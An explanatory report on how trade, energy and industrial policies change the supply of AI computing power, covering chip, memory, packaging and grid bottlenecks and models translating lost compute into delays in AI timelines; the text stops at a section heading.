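# Judging trade, energy and industrial policies by their effects on the supply of AI computing power

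## The question, and how AI computing power is supplied

Trade, energy and industrial policies can change how much computing power is available for artificial intelligence, even when governments adopt them for other reasons. For example, a government might give the owner of a chip factory in an earthquake zone a grant to anchor its machines and strengthen its floors. The grant protects the factory's workers, its output and the jobs that depend on it. If the factory makes AI chips, the grant also raises the expected world supply of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is a 2% chance each year of an earthquake strong enough to stop the plant for six months, the average loss is 1% of a year's output. Protection that prevents the stoppage saves that 1%.

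The lives and wages saved are the grant's direct effect, meaning what a policy does for the purpose that led a government to adopt it. An indirect effect here means what a policy does to the world by changing the supply of compute, the computing power available to train, test and run AI systems. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts it as one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical goods that very few firms can make, so a policy about earthquakes, tariffs or power lines can affect AI.

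Between the grant and any verdict on its indirect effect lie four links. The policy changes the price or quantity of some input, such as factory output or electricity. That changes the stock of compute. The stock of compute changes when AI reaches a given level of ability (estimates of such dates are known as AI timelines). The earlier or later date then makes the outcome better or worse. As a rough approximation the links multiply:

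indirect effect = (change in the input) × (compute gained per unit of input) × (months gained per unit of compute) × (value of each month gained)

A product is zero if any factor is zero, and its sign is unknown if the sign of any factor is unknown. So a judgement about the policy fails if any one link is weak, however good the evidence for the other three. The factory's owner might have strengthened the building without the grant. The chips the grant saves might go unused for lack of memory or electricity. Extra chips might bring the date forward by only hours. And someone who knew the date exactly would still have to decide whether an earlier arrival is good, which is close to a question that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised in 2013 about economic growth.

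### From raw materials to a running data center

The supply chain starts with refined materials. Chip factories use very pure silicon, metals such as tungsten for the electrical contacts inside a chip, and gases such as helium for cooling. China mines most of the world's tungsten. The United States and Qatar are the largest producers of helium, which they recover from natural gas, so new helium supply depends on gas projects that take years to build.

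Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). In October 2026 it said that its planned capacity would not fully meet demand in either year (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers were by then trying to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

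The factories use these machines to make only part of an AI chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, covers three components in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026): logic chips, which do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory, and the advanced packaging that joins the two.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the logic chips. Epoch AI estimates that it does about nine-tenths of the world's advanced chipmaking. The chips leave the factory line roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships. Building a new factory takes far longer, and how much longer depends on its location. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional plant in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, which should begin volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Its second plant in Arizona, announced in December 2022, should start in the third quarter of 2027, nearly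 five years after the announcement, and that is earlier than previously planned. Both schedules come from TSMC's October earnings call, transcribed in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). On the same call TSMC said it had nearly 25 construction projects under way and kept its capital spending for 2026 at $60–64 billion.

That is a lot of building for a company whose capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. TSMC nevertheless expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. It reached that view after checking its customers' finances and the electricity available to their data centers, and it sent a team to the United States to look at the sites. A chipmaker has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but it also loses money on factories it doesn't need.

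High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it. An analyst cited by Tom's Hardware estimates that a gigabyte of it can use about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Making more memory for AI therefore leaves less for everything else. Micron has said that it can meet only half to two-thirds of the demand it expects from key customers. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025. Some buyers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines for them, but the shortage should still last through 2027.

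Advanced packaging mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC does most of this work too, about eight weeks before shipment. Its monthly capacity for the main process grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. Logic factories cannot expand nearly that fast. The remaining shortfall was on course to narrow from about 20% to about 10% during 2026, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026).

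Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then build the packaged chips into servers. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are among the largest, with plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. This step expands fairly quickly. When Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced server plants in Texas with Foxconn and Wistron in April 2025, it expected mass production to ramp up within 12 to 15 months.

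The servers need a data center, which typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), though more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late. Waiting for transformers, circuit breakers or batteries can cause delays. These parts make up less than 10% of the construction cost, but no data center can open without them, as an executive at the developer Crusoe pointed out in remarks repeated in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026).

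Builders measure data centers by the electricity they can draw, and a gigawatt is about what one large nuclear reactor produces. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast in *Datacenters 2027* that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, roughly as much as it had built in total up to 2024. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction site by site and sells the results. The investor Brad Gerstner thought an earlier forecast of 43 gigawatts was too high and expected about 25. Against his estimate, the firm could cite 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts.

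The last step is the connection to the power grid, where waiting times vary most. A region can run short of substations and lines even when the country has electricity to spare, and high-voltage lines need land, permits and years of construction. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes housing developers in West London who learned they might wait until 2037 for a connection, partly because data centers had taken up local capacity. In Ireland, data centers' share of electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and the regulator now requires new ones to provide their own generation or storage.

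Different steps have limited production at different times. Packaging was the limit in late 2024 and memory in 2025, and by 2026 SemiAnalysis saw factory capacity for both logic and memory as the limit. The same grant or tariff can therefore affect supply a good deal in one year and hardly at all in another.

### Size, sign, duration and place

The sign of an effect is whether it is good or bad on balance, which is a separate question from its size. Engineers can estimate how many chips an earthquake-proof factory will save, and economists can estimate how many of those chips will be used, but neither estimate settles whether the world is better off with them. If an effect turns out to be ten times larger than anyone thought, its sign matters more but is no easier to determine.

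The effect of a policy also depends on how long it lasts. If a factory that makes 100 chips a month closes for three months and then returns to its previous output, it loses 300 chips. A tax that permanently cuts output by 10% reduces it by only 10 chips a month, but the total loss passes 300 after two and a half years and keeps growing. If the industry is expanding quickly, the chips lost in the closure also become a smaller share of all existing chips each year, while the tax continues to cut output by 10%.

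On September 21, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data center projects. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, called a prolonged freeze the biggest risk to their forecast of American construction, because Texas accounts for close to 30% of the capacity due in 2028. They also judged that some projects could absorb a pause that ended around December. Mesa (2026) reported in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that the agency was issuing permits again by November 16. This temporary halt lasted eight weeks at most, so it probably delayed some openings but had little effect on total capacity.

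A policy can also move compute from one country to another and leave the world's supply about the same. If a subsidy persuades TSMC to build a planned factory in Arizona instead of Tainan, the American share rises. World output might even fall for a while, because the Arizona plants have taken much longer to build. Memory went through a similar shift in 2025. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls closed off that market. The memory then went to other buyers. Epoch AI shows that by the second half of 2025, four American chip designers were using nearly all of the world's supply. Such a shift may be what matters most to someone concerned with the balance of power between the United States and China, but the world total is a better starting point for someone who cares about when advanced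 AI first arrives anywhere.

### Where AI policy begins

Those export controls are AI policy because their purpose is to govern who gets AI chips. A policy's purpose determines whether it counts as AI policy, whatever its physical effect. Sastry and colleagues discuss other such measures, including a registry of AI chips, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and deliberate changes to the overall pace of AI progress. People who propose these measures can argue openly about the consequences for AI. The harder cases are tariffs, grid rules, broad chip subsidies and disaster protection, which affect AI as a by-product, often without anyone having assessed the effect.

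Local bans on new data centers are hard to place on either side of that line. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) counts 173 such moratoriums passed by American governments in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. By the day after the November midterms, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers and had favoured tighter control in 46 of them (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). The bans resemble AI policy because they stop construction of the buildings that house AI chips, but the reasons for them are mostly local concerns about electricity bills, water, noise and emissions. When New York became the first state to pause large data centers, in July 2026, the governor spoke of protecting ratepayers, the environment, the grid and communities, according to the announcement quoted in *How to Use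 Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026). By the test of purpose, New York's pause is not AI policy, but an identical ban that a town passed to slow AI down would be, even though both would stop construction.

So far the bans have had little effect on supply. In September 2026 Barkin and colleagues estimated that only 1.5 of roughly 20 gigawatts planned inside areas with local restrictions faced delay. An October update put the figure at 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, across three projects and excluding the Texas freeze, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Both estimates come from the same firm, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Still, the explanation offered for the small effect is plausible: most bans exclude the project's site, cover a permit the developer already holds, or expire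 before the developer needs one. Projects due in 2028 are less protected, because most of the 62 gigawatts of new American capacity that SemiAnalysis expects that year has not started construction.

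## What economic theory says about when a policy changes compute supply

A policy can affect the supply of compute by changing the price of an input or the quantity available. A tariff on a metal makes every chip that contains it slightly more expensive to produce, while an export ban on the same metal may leave a chip factory with none. Economists treat these cases differently because an input that costs almost nothing can still be essential to production.

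### Price effects

When an input's price rises, the effect on a product's cost depends on the input's cost share, the fraction of the product's cost spent on that input. If the cost share is s, the input's price rises by a fraction t, and the manufacturer uses the same amount as before, the product's cost rises by a fraction s × t. For example, if a metal makes up 1% of the cost of producing a chip and its price triples (a 200% increase, so t = 2), the chip costs 0.01 × 2 = 2% more to produce. The increase is smaller if the manufacturer can use less of the metal.

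A chip's buyer might hardly notice a 2% increase in production costs. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). Production therefore cost TSMC about $34 for every $100 that customers paid, and a 2% increase would add about 70 cents. The effect on the number of chips sold depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1%. Even if a 1% higher price cut purchases by 1%, adding those 70 cents to the price would reduce sales by less than 1%.

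High-bandwidth memory makes up nearly two-thirds of spending on AI chip components, so a 10% increase in its price raises total component costs by more than 6%.

If the metal disappears altogether, the formula no longer applies. When every chip needs some of the metal and it has no substitute, production stops as soon as stocks run out, whether the metal accounts for 1% of the cost or 60%.

### Concentration and lost supply

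A sudden loss of supply is most dangerous when one firm or one country supplies nearly everything. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a State University of New York working paper, Akimitsu (2026) measured concentration in each layer of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

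Akimitsu leaves out the squared market shares of small suppliers that the data group together, so each score is a minimum. In advanced packaging, for example, TSMC's 90% share gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 8,100, and the other 10% of the market adds nothing. The last column shows 10,000 divided by the score, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
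|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that the danger from minerals with concentrated production is lost supply, not higher prices, because minerals are such a small part of a chip's cost. China required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, yet Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American chip designers increased their spending on components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. That increase fits the claim that higher mineral prices matter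 little, but it is a poor test of the danger from lost supply, because the ban applied to the United States and TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan.

The index has limits, several of which Akimitsu acknowledges. A supplier with a large share may be unable to raise its price if its customers are powerful. Many of the chip figures are analysts' estimates, and the figure for cloud computing is based on revenue, not installed capacity. The table also mixes firms with countries. China's 99% is the right number for judging an export ban, which can stop every Chinese producer at once, but it is a poor guide to the damage from an earthquake at one Chinese plant.

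The index also doesn't measure how quickly others could replace a lost supplier. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium, and Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing ore processing could yield five times today's gallium production. Adding the recovery equipment requires no new mine. ASML's lithography machines have almost the same score as gallium, but nobody could replace them by adding equipment to existing plants.

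### Binding constraints

We also can't tell from concentration whether more of an input would be useful today. AI chips need processors, memory, packaging and electricity in roughly fixed proportions, so the scarcest of these, which economists call the binding constraint, limits the total compute supply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month the world has enough memory for 100,000 AI chips, enough electricity for 110,000, enough packaging for 120,000 and enough processors for 130,000. It can then make and run 100,000 chips. A subsidy that expands packaging by 20,000 adds nothing. Expanding memory by 20,000 adds only 10,000, because electricity then becomes the limit. A fire that destroys packaging for 15,000 chips doesn't change the total, but one that destroys packaging for 30,000 cuts it to 90,000. So extra capacity increases supply only at the bottleneck, but a large enough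 loss at any stage reduces it.

A binding constraint also weakens the effect of price changes on supply in the short run. When buyers compete for a fixed amount of memory, they bid its price far above the cost of making it. A modest tariff on servers reduces what those buyers will pay for memory, but the memory makers still sell everything they produce. The tariff comes out of their profits, and the number of working AI chips stays the same. The tariff can still reduce supply a few years later if lower profits lead memory makers to build fewer factories.

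### What limits compute in late 2026

Most sources name memory as the scarce input. Intel's CEO, Lip-Bu Tan, has said that it may become even scarcer in 2027 (Fan 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). According to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, SK Hynix had reportedly sold its entire 2026 output and stopped taking new orders for major products. TechSoda attributed the continued wait for AI chips to the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, since the chips were taking as long as before to arrive even though packaging had become easier to get. Some of the demand may be precautionary. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding by street traders and large manufacturers.

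Logic chips are nearly as tight a constraint. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC was expanding. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, packaging was still tight in July, but TSMC was on course to roughly double its capacity during the year.

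Others put the limit outside the chip industry. Liu (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* that research firms at an industry forum in October 2026 named power and the grid, slow construction, immature technology and funding as obstacles to American data centers. Akimitsu calls the queue for grid connections the binding constraint on electricity. A typical new American generator waits about five years to connect, up from less than two in 2008. But this figure covers only power plants, and a data center may be able to draw on existing plants or generate its own electricity.

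Data centers used only 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, so their electricity use can grow much faster than the total supply if they take a larger share of it. A Stanford course page from April 2026 therefore makes a misleading comparison when it names energy as the bottleneck for all AI compute because energy capacity grows by 15% a year and chip production by 45%. Nvidia reported in November 2026 that its quarterly data center revenue had risen 110% in a year to $107.6 billion. Higher prices may explain part of that rise, but customers would hardly spend so much if usable compute could grow by only 15% a year.

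Investors worried more about financing. 박 reported that technology shares such as Samsung and SK Hynix fell sharply on the day of TSMC's October call amid concerns about funding, interest rates and a possible slowdown in AI development. Nvidia's results a month later suggest that financing was not yet limiting purchases, though lenders can cut funding much faster than companies can build factories.

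On balance, memory and advanced logic limit how many AI chips the world can make in late 2026, while power and construction delay their use at particular sites. More memory capacity would raise the world total, while a new power line would help mainly where chips or buildings lack electricity. The bottleneck has already moved more than once, and it may have moved again by the time a factory subsidized today opens in 2028 or later.

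### Who goes without in a shortage

Scarce inputs usually go to the buyers who will pay most. A cloud company that expects large revenues from an AI chip can accept a much higher price for the memory in it, but the same increase might wipe out the profit on a cheap phone. Higher prices "are not a binding constraint" for the largest AI buyers, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Memory can account for up to 30% of input costs for phones and laptops. Dell expected to raise the price of its computers by 15–20%, and IndustryWeek's *Another Chip Shortage Is on the Horizon* estimated that the average new smartphone would cost 14% more. Carmakers also need a long time to test and approve parts from a new supplier. Universities and smaller AI companies lose out too, so a shortage can shift compute towards the largest firms even when the total does not fall.

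AI buyers can replace lost supply by outbidding other customers, but only up to the amount those customers still use. In 2025 the four leading AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. If an earthquake destroyed a tenth of that production, other customers together would have to give up 11% of their supply (10 out of 88) for AI to lose nothing. Data centers of all kinds use roughly 70% of the world's memory, so if a tenth of it were lost, everyone else would have to give up a third of their supply to keep data centers fully supplied. The four designers used over 90% of high-bandwidth memory, so other buyers could not cover a 10% loss even by giving up all of theirs. Manufacturers can convert ordinary memory lines to replace some of the lost supply, but that takes time.

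A general chip shortage may affect phones and cars before AI, but a loss of specialised parts would reduce AI compute almost at once. AI also becomes less protected from general shortages as it grows. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as Nvidia's next generation of chips moves to a newer TSMC process and AI takes a larger share of that capacity.

Governments could override the market by rationing memory. In 2026 nine American industry associations asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to ensure that existing memory capacity reached makers of consumer products, and Senator Bernie Moreno pressed the administration on behalf of carmakers. If the government reserved memory for those industries, AI companies could no longer outbid them for it and would bear more of the shortage. The three big memory makers oppose intervention, saying it would distort the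 market. Apple has instead suggested allowing Chinese memory in consumer devices, which would give phone makers more memory without taking any from data centers.

Rationing becomes more likely as a shortage gets worse and more voters notice it. Outbidding is therefore a reasonable assumption for a modest shortage but a risky one for a disaster that shuts down much of the industry.

### Why supply responds slowly

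High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but a new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production. Ordering equipment and converting existing lines also take years, according to the abstract of a talk for the industry association SEMI by Mike Howard of the research firm TechInsights. Memory makers also fear that new factories will leave them with too much capacity when demand cools, as CIGI notes, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the same risk. A year of high prices may lead to little construction if manufacturers expect prices to fall again.

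Epoch AI included this slow response in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI and the economy affect each other. Let g be the amount of compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. With the model's default settings, an exponent of 4 and a timescale of two years, the cost of the last unit added is

(1 + 2g)³

times what it would be if the industry expanded very slowly. Adding 10% a year makes the last unit 1.7 times as expensive. Adding 50% makes it 8 times as expensive, and adding 100% makes it 27 times as expensive.

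Some evidence supports the timescale. In a sample of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, construction took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region. The exponent is mostly a judgement that compute is harder to expand than ordinary capital. Epoch AI allows exponents from 3 to 5 and timescales from one to four years. At 100% growth, that range makes the last unit anywhere from 4 to 625 times as expensive. It is reasonable to believe that rapid expansion is costly, but we can't use the model to determine how costly. The model also uses a single curve for the whole industry, although packaging has expanded much faster than logic.

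We can still use the default curve to quantify the earlier comparison between a lasting tax and a temporary closure. Suppose the industry adds 50% to the stock each year and old chips drop out at the model's default rate of 30% a year. Epoch AI based that rate on failures in a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. If buyers value chips as much as before, a permanent 10% tax on new compute reduces g by about 6%. The stock is then 3% below its previous path after one year and 9% below after three. The gap keeps growing because a smaller stock makes the next expansion more expensive. In practice it would probably grow more slowly, since buyers would pay more as compute became scarcer.

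Suppose instead that all production stops for three months and then returns to the planned level. The stock of chips is at first about 12% below the level it would otherwise have reached, but less than 3% below after three years, because by then many of the missing chips would have gone out of use anyway and the stock would be much larger. Buyers can also spend the money they saved during the stoppage on newer, better chips, which would shrink the gap further. The stoppage therefore has a much larger effect than the tax in the first year but a smaller one after three years.

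## What models say about compute supply and the arrival of advanced AI

If a policy removes 10% of the compute available to AI developers, advanced AI should arrive somewhat later. Estimating the delay requires a model of how AI ability depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides the most direct one. It measures ability by the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years.

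### Why the horizon should grow in proportion to compute

The derivation starts from effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic quality A. An algorithm twice as good gives the same result with half the compute. Suppose a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Then

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. Call this experimental compute E. In the standard economic model of research, the speed at which A improves is proportional to

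A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ. For that growth rate to hold steady, the increase in E must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

When compute is growing as fast as it has been, algorithmic progress settles close to this rate within months. If developers also keep the same split between training and experiments, C and E both grow at some rate g, and

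growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because the horizon and compute have both grown steadily. The growth rate of the horizon is then a fixed multiple of g, the growth rate of compute, so halving g also halves the growth rate of the horizon. These are continuous growth rates, so half the rate of a yearly tripling is growth of about 1.7 times a year, not 1.5.

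### The test and the forecast

If γ is constant, then among models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute, a plot of the horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should be a straight line, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). Meta trained the large Llama models on no more text than the small ones, which wasted some of their compute. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

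That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it is based on 30 data points from two families, and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. Returns to compute may also diminish at the top of the range. The test covers only training compute, so it can't show whether experiments or researchers drive algorithmic progress, which is what the main objections to the model concern.

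Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if the past trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows. If returns to compute diminish, the delays would be longer.

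The horizon has since grown faster than the forecast assumed. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more and longer tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but since 2023 it was only 131 days, or nearly sevenfold growth a year. Unless the growth of developers' compute sped up by a similar proportion, something besides compute contributed, and the model's fixed ratio no longer fits recent data. METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to about six weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

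One-month tasks may not be far off either. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had by itself rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit, which Epoch AI thought would take an engineer weeks. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only hours or days at 90% reliability. Both 2029 and 2033 now look late for such tasks, though they are less obviously wrong for tasks that are hard to check.

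The OpenAI projection is harder to judge because its slowdown starts only around 2028. Compute has grown quickly so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argued that growth in compute, investment and energy could all continue to 2030. The forecast is best read as illustrating what a slowdown would do, and the method can be applied to much smaller changes.

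### From lost compute to days of delay

Suppose a policy permanently lowers compute by a fraction x below the path it would have followed, and compute otherwise multiplies by k each year. The delay is the time compute needs to grow back to where it would have been:

delay in years = −ln(1 − x) / ln(k)

If compute triples yearly, a lasting 10% cut in compute delays progress by 0.105 / 1.099 = 0.096 years, or 35 days. The delay doesn't depend on γ, λ or β, because they scale the loss and the yearly progress equally.

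| Lasting cut in compute | If compute doubles yearly | If it triples | If it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| 1% | 5 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 55 days | 35 days | 28 days |
| 25% | 151 days | 96 days | 76 days |

The full delay takes time to build up because a cut shrinks training runs at once, while algorithms fall behind only gradually as developers run fewer experiments. With an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which Whitfill and colleagues quote, the delay would start at about 18 days and grow to 35.

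The table also applies only to compute that developers use for training and research. A 10% cut in world supply might reduce a leading developer's research compute by much less than 10%, since the developer can outbid other buyers or serve fewer customers to free up compute for experiments.

A policy that slows the growth of compute delays a milestone more the further away the milestone is. If compute triples yearly, a milestone three years away needs 3³ = 27 times today's compute. If growth falls to 2.5 times a year, reaching 27 times takes ln(27) / ln(2.5) = 3.6 years, a delay of about seven months. A milestone six years away would slip by 14 months. After three years, the slower growth leaves compute 42% below its old path, a drop that very few tariffs or subsidies could cause.

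Temporary losses fade quickly at this rate of growth. Consider the earlier example of a three-month stoppage of all chip production, this time with the stock of compute tripling yearly and no chips wearing out. The stock is 24% short when production resumes, which is a three-month delay. A year later, the missing chips are 8% of a much larger stock, and the delay is 28 days. It falls to nine days after two years and three days after three years. The true delay would shrink a little more slowly because some research would also be lost while compute was short.

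### How much dates move in other models

Other forecasters use compute alongside research labour. Thomas Kwa set out a fairly simple version in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Let S be software efficiency, C compute, L human research labour and f the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. Software improves at the speed

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

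People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so as the fraction f of tasks that AI can do rises, each remaining task gets more human attention. f rises with C × S along an S-shaped curve. Compute therefore enters the model twice, as an input to research and as a factor in the ability of the AI that helps with research. In Kwa's main scenario, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and AI can do 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

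Kwa found that this date depends most on how fast ideas get harder to find and on how much automation each gain in ability brings. The published sensitivity analysis doesn't vary the supply of compute, but it can be varied in the equations. With every parameter in the middle of its range, a permanent 10% cut in compute from January 2026 delays 99% automation by roughly eight weeks. That is longer than the 35 days above mainly because compute is only about doubling each year by the time the milestone arrives. The proportional formula gives almost the same delay at that growth rate, even though it omits the human and AI labour that Kwa's model includes.

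The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, introduced a more detailed model with 33 parameters in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). One milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kwa found that changing a single parameter, which controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the milestone's date from 2028 to 2049. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved the median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that slower growth in compute and labour further in the future stretches the late end of the range.

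A revision of more than a year in one quarter is far larger than the effect of any policy in the table. The table is still useful because a model can estimate the difference between two scenarios well even when it estimates the date in each poorly. Kwa's model and the proportional model agree about that difference, but their agreement is weak evidence because they make similar assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that influential compute-based models still lack independent validation.

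### Whether researchers can replace compute

If developers can make up for missing chips by hiring people or using AI to plan experiments better, a cut in compute matters less. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version of their model in which algorithmic progress also depends on human researchers. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The result depends on how fast staff grows. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year while compute tripled, the same formula would give a slowdown of about 36%.

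That version assumes a particular degree of substitution between compute and researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure it from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A shortage of one input is fairly easy to cover with the other if the elasticity is above 1, but becomes a bottleneck if it is below 1.

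Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. But the largest models also grew, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

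The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so the estimate provides little evidence about what would happen if that number fell. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. In September 2026 they still considered the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

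Unlike human labour, AI labour runs on the same chips as experiments, so a company short of chips can run fewer AI assistants as well as fewer experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests AI labour has become very valuable in research.

### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

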